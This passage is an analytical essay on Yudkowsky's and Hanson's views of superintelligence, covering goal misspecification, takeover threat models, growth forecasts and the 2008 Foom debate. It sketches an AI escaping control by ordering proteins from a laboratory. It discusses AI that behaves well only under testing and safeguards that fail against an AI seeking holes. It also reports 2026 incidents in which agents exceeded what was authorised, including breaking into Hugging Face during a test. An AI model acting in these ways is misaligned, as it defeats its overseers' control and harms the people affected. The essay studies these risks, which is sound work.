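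Some of Yudkowsky's own reasoning implied that the danger would grow as computers got faster. He argued that faster computers would make it easier to build an AI by trial and error, without much insight, but no easier to understand how to make it kind. The longer the work took, the less its builders would need to know. If computing power became abundant enough, he thought humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects but not among a hundred, because one that neglected safety would win. He concluded that people should build a Friendly AI early, while building one still required researchers clever enough to see the danger.

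### Who gets to choose the goals

If a superintelligence's goals have to come from people, people will disagree about them. Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 was Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The first superintelligence would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

Suppose a man asks for a glass of acid, thinking it is water. A helpful machine should act on what he would ask for if he knew what was in the glass. Extrapolation applies the same reasoning to moral views. A slave owner in 1800 might no longer want slavery if he had lived for a year as a slave and had unlimited time to think about it. Yudkowsky did not want to fix the morality of 2004 forever, just as nobody now would want the morality of 1800.

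He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the first AI. If its makers choose its goals, everybody else has a reason to sabotage the project or start their own, but they have much less reason to if the AI would do the same thing whoever switched it on. In a discussion with Hanson under *What I Think, If Not Why*, he compared this to sharing a pie. Someone who divides it into three equal shares and someone who takes the whole pie have both made a choice, but they are not on the same moral level.

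The proposal weakens the motive to fight without removing it. Someone who would rather own the solar system than share it still gains by building his own machine. Religious believers may fear that their extrapolated selves would lose their faith, and so see the plan as an attack on it. A government also has to trust that its rival is building the fair version, which it cannot easily check. The plan depends on how much people would agree if they knew more. If they still wanted opposite things, the machine would have little to act on, and its makers would have to decide what it should do.

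### Why he feared mistakes more than villains

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if terrorists programmed the first AI. He answered in the 2004 paper that he would worry about them after he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-meaning researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital. The researchers were much more likely to build it first, and if nobody knew how to give a machine the goals they intended, the result would be the same whoever built it.

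A tyrant cannot misuse a superintelligence until somebody has worked out how to set its goals. Suppose one project in five is run by people who want to rule the world, and let *q* be the chance that the first builder, whoever it is, can give the machine the intended goals. The chance of losing control is then 1 − *q*, and the chance of tyranny is *q*/5. As *q* rises from 10 to 95 per cent, the chance of losing control falls from 90 to 5 per cent, while the chance of tyranny rises from 2 to 19 per cent. The two dangers are equally likely when *q* is about 83 per cent.

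Yudkowsky's ranking therefore depends on how hard it is to set an AI's goals, and progress on that problem makes misuse a greater worry. The ranking also applies only to superintelligence. Someone who wants a weaker AI to help with a plague or a coup needs it to obey only most of the time and for a while, and existing systems come much closer to that.

In his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky distinguished two ways for well-meaning builders to fail. They may succeed in building something that was a bad idea, as idealists did when they set up communist states, or they may build something other than what they meant to. To illustrate the second, he told a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did very well, but it had learned to recognise the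 weather, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones.

He gave a similar example that year in *Magical Categories*. Somebody trains an AI to make people happy by showing it pictures of smiles as good examples and pictures of frowns, cats and boats as bad ones. Once the AI is powerful, it finds it can make microscopic smiling faces out of molecules. These fit everything it learned, and it can produce them in far greater numbers than happy people.

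Adding examples does little to narrow down the rule a machine learns. A black-and-white picture of only ten by ten dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. A rule for sorting such pictures must give a yes or a no for each form, so there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining rules, so a thousand examples halve the number a thousand times, but it would take about 10³⁰ halvings to leave a single rule. The machine picks among the remaining rules according to its way of learning, which may not match ours.

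The chapter also describes how an AI with the wrong goals might escape. The AI designs proteins and emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order. It then gets someone, by payment or trickery, to mix the contents of the laboratory's parcels, which assemble into the first nanomachines. Nine years earlier, Yudkowsky had looked forward to an AI getting into a nanotechnology laboratory. He now described almost the same sequence of events, and only his view of the AI's goals had changed.

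In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought somebody should build a superintelligent AI. He believed that an AI with good goals and nanotechnology could solve more or less any problem that can be solved by thinking or moving atoms. He considered curing cancer too small an example, because a mind that learned to program living cells would also cure diabetes without treating it as a separate project. But *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, said that the institute he had founded to reach the singularity now aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

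### If anyone builds it

To become an opponent, Yudkowsky also had to give up a second belief, that a small, careful group could work out how to set a machine's goals before anyone else built one. He had given it up by 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, president of the institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, whichever company or country built it.

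Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI systems. A training program adjusts the billions of numbers in a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to differ from the ones the developers rewarded, and compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and people ended up with a taste for sweetness. Once they were clever enough, they invented sweeteners with no energy in them. People also use contraception even when they understand that natural selection favoured having children. In the same way, an AI may understand exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue other goals.

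Such a machine could harm people without hating them. It would seek energy and materials for its own purposes, and people would be in the way or might build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers get only one real attempt. Developers can test a weak system and correct it, but if a system strong enough to defeat humanity fails, nobody will be left to correct it.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution is a poor guide to AI development. Evolution could not plan ahead, while developers can choose the training material, examine the network and retrain it when it misbehaves. He also thought that a machine with slightly wrong goals might prefer making a deal with people to risking an attempt to overthrow them. These are real advantages for the developers, but they don't help if a machine learns to behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

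Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the claim that humanity gets only one attempt depends on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, and that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hardly defends this assumption. If the systems improve gradually, developers get many attempts, each slightly more dangerous than the last. They might still fail, but they would have made and studied smaller mistakes first. Yudkowsky had argued at length in his debate with Hanson that the rise would be sudden.

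Some critics also think it counts against Yudkowsky that present AI systems can tell a happy person from a molecular smiley and explain the difference. In 2001 he had suggested that if an AI fully understood how people judge what is friendly, the hardest compromises in its design might be unnecessary. He answers that he expected a superintelligence to understand such things and doubted that it would care. That is consistent with the fears he has expressed since 2008, but the critics have a point. Developers once had no way to write down what they meant by kindness, and they now have systems that can grade behaviour for it fairly well. They still do not know how to make sure that training on those grades gives an AI kindness as a lasting goal.

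The economist Bryan Caplan had gone through an earlier version of the argument point by point. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", the premise Yudkowsky took so long to reach, but found the rest of that point too full of jargon to judge. In 2017 the two bet on whether AI would destroy the world before 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, since Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not destroyed the world by then.

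Even if machines are not automatically nice, much more is needed to conclude that everyone will die. An AI whose goals its makers did not choose might be indifferent, odd or mostly harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that nearly any large ambition is easier to achieve with more resources and no opposition. This argument is persuasive for a machine with unlimited ambitions, but much less so for one whose goal is to finish a task and stop.

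In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the evaluation group METR reported in August. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, according to the Anadolu Agency. The incidents show that current systems sometimes go well beyond what anyone authorised in order to complete a task. They do not show that the systems have lasting goals of their own or intend harm, and METR thought the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

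### Back among the Extropians

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky met More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More for an online debate, about thirty years after they began arguing on the Extropians' list. The writer who covered it for Mindplex says he belongs to the hardline pro-AI camp, and he attributes several of the arguments only to "other participants".

Max More still thinks the greater danger is going without the technology. He said that ageing is killing everyone and that artificial general intelligence could help to stop it. He made the same argument against Joy about a different technology, and it has the same weakness here. People who die of old age are survived by others, but a superintelligence would leave no survivors if Yudkowsky is right.

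Vita-More questioned whether machines need to share our goals. She told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." That is a fair point about friends, but they can live with their differences partly because none of them could overpower the rest, whereas a superintelligence could overpower us.

Sandberg and Yudkowsky discussed the origin of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that destroys everything to make paperclips, and each thought he might have come up with the idea. Mindplex does not attribute a position to Sandberg by name on whether superintelligence would empower or endanger people.

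Yudkowsky said that Friendly AI had failed. He had imagined programmers who understood every part of the mind they were building, but the companies now leading the field train systems whose workings nobody can read. Others answered that today's language models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which might be transparent and reason step by step like a scientist. Nobody has built such an AI, and a company with an opaque system that sells well has little reason to wait for it. The Mindplex writer replied that all complex minds, including human ones, are black boxes to some degree. But people have had thousands of years to learn what other people are likely to do, and no single person is strong enough to kill everybody else.

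Some participants preferred what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, which layers several imperfect safeguards so that their holes rarely line up. If four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten and fail independently, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through all four. This works well against accidents, but a superintelligence trying to get through would look for the holes, and the safeguards would then tend to fail together.

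They also disagreed about misuse. Yudkowsky proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. His opponents wanted a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered germs and "lawyer bots" against harmful AIs, similar to the active shields Drexler had hoped for. Some also suggested that people could keep up by merging with AI, but Yudkowsky doubted this.

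Yudkowsky wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply. He would call it a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war. In the book, he and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

This is the relinquishment he called impossible in 2001, when he thought that "we" could not agree on it and that faster computers would eventually bring AI within reach of a lone hacker in a basement. Agreement is still difficult, as the slow talks between Washington and Beijing show. The lone hacker looks like a less pressing problem while the leading systems still need large data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to train a given system with less computing power, so the limit of eight chips would have to fall over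 time and inspectors would have to look in more places. A treaty could give people years, perhaps decades, to learn how to set a machine's goals, though the younger Yudkowsky would have asked who would enforce it after that.

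## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could take over

Yudkowsky's call for a treaty stems from his belief that a single AI project could overpower the rest of the world. Robin Hanson has doubted this since the 1990s. Like Yudkowsky, he expects machine minds to transform the economy, perhaps very suddenly, but he thinks many owners, firms and machines would share the resulting power, though far from equally.

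### What copying does to wages

Hanson (1994) wrote in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, that after nine years of AI research he suspected designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. He thought copying a brain into a computer would take much less understanding. People would need to know how each small part responds to its neighbours, but not how the parts together produce thought, much as a programmer can move software to a new kind of machine without knowing how the software works.

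Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. A lender offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start out in debt and without her possessions, spouse or job. If she thinks the copy would still find its life worth living, she agrees, and she has the same reason to agree to the next one.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, while a copy of an uploaded lawyer needs $8,000 for hardware and electricity and $4,000 to repay the loan that funded it. If the uploaded lawyer would accept life on that budget, lenders can keep funding copies until contract lawyers earn only $12,000. A human lawyer who needs $30,000 for food and rent would have to quit well before then. Most uploads might refuse such a life, but Hanson's argument requires only a few to accept it. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

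Hanson expected this competition to change what most minds value. People would make the most copies of themselves if they were happy to work for very little, or if they saw deleting a copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Lenders would speed up this change by looking for such people. Hanson mostly accepted it, but Bostrom later thought that stopping a similar process might require a singleton.

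People who own land, shares or computers would gain, because total wealth would grow quickly. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," Hanson wrote. The few people who were copied many times would also gain by their own standards, since they had chosen many poor copies over one rich original. People who live on wages and own very little would lose.

Hanson advised readers to buy a wide range of assets and perhaps to sell part of their future wages. He told politicians to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology, though he admitted that political systems often fail to find such deals. He also noted that, counted per copy, this tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. The advice to buy assets is little help to people with no money to invest, and the poorest half of the world's population owns only about 2 per cent of its wealth.

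Hanson also foresaw a form of concentration, in which billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs. If politicians delayed uploading, computers would be cheaper by the time it began, so the first uploads could copy themselves even faster. He therefore wanted the technology sooner, to make the change less sudden and less unequal.

Hanson was not very worried that uploads would take over by force. He pointed out that short people could murder all the tall people tonight, but they would then have to wonder whether blond people would come for them next week, and some of their best friends are tall. He concluded that uploads should live and trade among ordinary people. But his own forecast of a few dozen families of near-identical copies weakens the comparison, because such copies might find it much easier to agree on a plan than short people, who are mostly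 strangers to one another.

Nobody has uploaded a person, and AI has advanced much faster than Hanson expected. His argument about wages still applies to any worker that can be copied cheaply. Its implications are harsher with AI, because an upload would earn its own income, while today's AI systems earn money for their owners. In a footnote, Hanson guessed that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, which looks shrewd now.

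### Why cleverer designers might not speed things up

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Hanson examined a scenario in which an engineer redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter and then keeps repeating the process. If each improvement is equally hard, each takes slightly less time than the last. The engineer would then become infinitely smart in a finite time, as computers do in the steeper versions of Kurzweil's model.

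Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. If each step is 2 per cent harder than the last, a mind that gets only 1 per cent smarter each time needs about 1 per cent longer for each step than for the one before, so it keeps improving but more and more slowly.

Hanson gave several examples of gains in ability that did not speed up further gains. Students learn how to learn, yet an extra year of school eventually adds less to their productivity. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip designers far more capable, but chips also became harder to design, so Moore's Law did not speed up. Hanson added that a single increase in intelligence might make the economy larger once without making it grow faster afterwards.

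These examples show that feedback can be too weak to cause an explosion, but, like More's argument about scientists, they concern human brains, not software. On the Extropians' list that September, Hanson argued that AI would need "lots of little insights", while Yudkowsky's analysis relied on a few big wins. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, the subscriber John Clark asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but people began to find them astronomically faster. Hanson said he would first have to hear why that would happen. One possible reason is that researchers could be copied in large numbers, and his own essay on uploads had shown how that might happen.

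### Three speeds of growth

Hanson thought that growth could speed up enormously, because it had done so before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until 2000) divides economic history into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He presented the idea to a wider audience, with rounder figures, in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008.

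| Era | Doubling time in the May 2000 version | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Speed-up in the 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | 60 times |

The two figures for industry differ because the earlier model treats the industrial era as a slow transition. In that model, industry starts to outweigh the older way of growing only in 2020, and the economy doubles every 6.3 years once the transition is complete.

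According to the May 2000 version, the economy would double in about two weeks if the next speed-up resembled earlier ones. In 2008 Hanson put the doubling time at a week to a month, but the figures beside that estimate give about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). His estimate fits the 6.3-year figure much better.

The forecast also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to the Extropians' list, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. By December, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) wrote that the data "weakly" suggested a doubling time measured in days.

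Three doubling times provide only two speed-ups. If both are random draws from one lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the standard formula gives an 80 per cent chance that the next doubling time will be between one day and five and a half years. The 95 per cent range runs from less than a second to about 800,000 years.

Hanson got a more precise answer by adding a third speed-up, from the era when animal brains were growing. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, which puts all three speed-ups in his model at factors between about 150 and 240. But he acknowledged that brain size is not obviously comparable with economic output. The world economy has also never grown as fast as the estimated doubling time of 6.3 years implies. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*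 that world output took nineteen years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Someone applying the method in 1700, knowing only about hunting and farming, would have expected output in the next era to double every 3.6 years. It has actually doubled about every fifteen, so the forecast would have been off by a factor of four, though much closer than a forecast that farming would continue as before. Hanson also tested his models on data up to 1900. One predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but the one he preferred predicted only 22-fold. The era that followed farming was already under way by 1900, so this test doesn't show whether he could have foreseen a new one.

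Other economists have studied the same history without dividing it into Hanson's eras. Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to it, treating the agricultural and industrial revolutions as only mild fluctuations. In the median case, his curve reaches infinite output in 2047. He did not take that literally, but thought it showed that the world economy might be less stable than most growth theory implies. He also recalled a 1960 warning from three scientists who fitted such a curve to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

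Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit this pattern. If they are right, growth within an era is not exponential, and Hanson's doubling times for industry describe only part of a curve whose percentage growth rate is falling.

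The history is a good reason to take another great speed-up seriously, but it is very weak evidence about the size or date of one. It is no evidence about who would own the new economy.

### The imaginary company

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could take over on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

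Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it would have almost unprecedented effects, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-programmed AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

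Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for millions of dollars. It has chosen a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked readers what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, since people who really expected such success would not behave that way.

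Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968, his team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and an early form of the web. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson did not blame this on a few missing insights, because he thought useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

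Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better software helped the team work, but the team's brains did most of the thinking and stayed the same. An AI that redesigned its own mind would improve the part that makes the improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to about 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every couple of minutes, but at 0.9994 it would have died out. He concluded that years of weak feedback in human research were a poor guide to what happens just above the threshold.

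Yudkowsky also objected to extending Hanson's eras into the future, as he had objected to extending Kurzweil's curves, because the old graphs recorded the work of human minds. He admitted that this reasoning gave only loose conclusions and no numbers. Hanson estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of eras would not continue as before.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong on the question of speed. But even if replacing the engineers makes progress much faster, it might do so for a hundred companies at once. To take over, one project also has to improve faster than all the others combined and keep them from copying it.

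Some past breakthroughs led to a complete takeover, and others did not. Yudkowsky pointed to the first molecule that copied itself, whose imperfect copies let evolution search for better designs. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Farmers and industrialists did not take over so completely, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. A farmer could watch what his neighbour planted, and a manufacturer could buy a rival's machine and take it apart.

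Hanson listed factors that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The leader's advantage tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins help bring later ones, or if the law stops others from copying. It tends to be smaller if firms need parts from one another or use the same standards. Firms that own stock in one another may also care less about who wins, and so share more of what they know. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. Hanson was not sure he understood this addition, which was close to the main point they disagreed on.

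Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 for a live debate at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. The motion was that whoever first started an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. By Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and favoured Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, a shift too small to prove much.

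Hanson later thought the main issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights about thinking in general. If a single insight could make an AI better at finding the next one than all other teams combined, Yudkowsky's scenario would follow. Hanson expected most improvements to be small and to help with particular tasks, so other teams could keep up by sharing them.

### One winner or an unequal market

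If one mind comes to dominate, as Yudkowsky argued, its goals will decide everything, which is why he cared so much about Friendly AI. He told Hanson that dominance need not be bad in itself, because a mind more powerful than all others could be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. But laws against monopoly would be useless against a mind that had already won, so somebody would have to get its goals right beforehand.

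People in Hanson's scenario would have more ways to protect themselves, including property, contracts and competition between employers and lenders. In 2008 he expected human labour to stop providing most income, while the wealth of people who owned land or machine businesses would grow about as fast as the economy. If output doubled every month, a woman who invested $1,000 at that rate of return would have about $4 million after a year, but a neighbour with nothing to invest would still have nothing. Hanson thought even a small part of the new wealth could let humans live comfortably, but somebody would have to give the neighbour a share.

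Her shares are also valuable only if faster and more numerous minds respect her ownership. Hanson's best answer is that these minds would use the same courts and markets to protect their own contracts, so robbing humans would make everyone's property less secure. This gives them a good reason not to rob humans, as long as human and machine affairs stay closely mixed. But he also expected fast machine minds to hold the important posts and push slow human committees and regulators aside. People might then be very rich but have almost no say in the rules that kept them rich. This outcome closely resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

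Very fast growth also makes a short lead more valuable, as with Sandberg's leaders and followers. Hanson's economy therefore stays competitive only if copying and trade speed up too.

In his post "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that believing in a lone winner was itself dangerous because it leaves each side little reason to compromise, as in Vinge's story of two states in a race. The belief could still be true, however, and people would then have a greater need for a treaty.

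### What the AI companies have shown so far

Neither man correctly predicted how powerful AI would be built. Hanson guessed that copied brains would come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand. Companies instead trained neural networks, which rely on what millions of people had already worked out and written down, as Hanson might have expected. But much the same method works for very different tasks, and a few general ideas contributed more to that than Hanson's view suggested.

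The record of which AI model leads favours Hanson. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. If one project had begun to pull away, its rivals should not have been able to overtake it so often.

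However, these figures count models, and a company can replace its own leading model with a newer one, so many of the seventeen changes could have happened without one company overtaking another. The index also leaves out systems that developers keep secret, as Hanson's UberTool planned to do with its best tools.

Copying has been quick as well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained numbers, so anybody with enough computers can run it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Hanson relied on this kind of leak, which makes a lasting monopoly harder. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months, so open models have not been catching up. In a hard takeoff, a four-month lead could be long enough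 for one project to take over.

Only a few companies can pay for the computing that the leading models require. This counts heavily against the idea that a small team in a basement could take over, which was close to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. But a few companies are hardly the broad market that Hanson described either. Success attracts customers and investors, who pay for the next data centre, so early wins make later ones more likely. Hanson listed this as one of the dangers. Another item on his list works against this advantage, because even the richest AI companies need chips from specialised manufacturers, which can also supply their rivals.

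Yudkowsky's case depends most on how far AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this as a set of loops in which better AI helps produce still better AI. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in the quantity before it, and they multiply the elasticities around the loop.

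As a simplified example, suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further 8 per cent, then 6.4 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink each round and total about 50 per cent. If the first 10 per cent instead led to 11, and that to 12.1, the gains would keep growing. From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which favours Hanson, but that they seem to be getting stronger, which favours Yudkowsky.

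They also distinguish narrow progress from broad progress. An AI might keep improving on the tests that AI researchers use without getting much better at other valuable work. If so, a company's AI could improve very quickly in the laboratory while the company still needed the rest of the economy, which would fit Hanson's view.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a possibility that their debate tended to obscure. In its model, as in Hanson's 1998 comment, the strength of the feedback competes with the growing difficulty of research. If organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can start to accelerate by itself even though no single organisation could. Yudkowsky could then be right about the speed and Hanson about the number of winners. This result is theoretical. In the model, feedback can also pass the threshold for such acceleration before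 anybody sees progress speed up, so the frequent changes of leader since 2024 are only weak evidence about what comes next.

Hanson was still sceptical in 2023, after chatbots had made many people more afraid of AI. He argued that the lone AI scenario required too many unlikely things to happen together: the AI would have to find a way to improve itself that was far better than any method the rest of the world had, its owners would have to fail to notice, and its goals would have to change drastically.

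Yudkowsky's present fear does not depend on one project winning, because he and Soares expect the same disaster whoever builds a superintelligence. If nobody can give a superintelligence the right goals, several competing ones might divide the world and still leave nothing for people. Hanson's evidence that rivals keep up does not address this fear. He would have to show that the machines would keep trading with people, or at least respect their property, once people had little left to offer.
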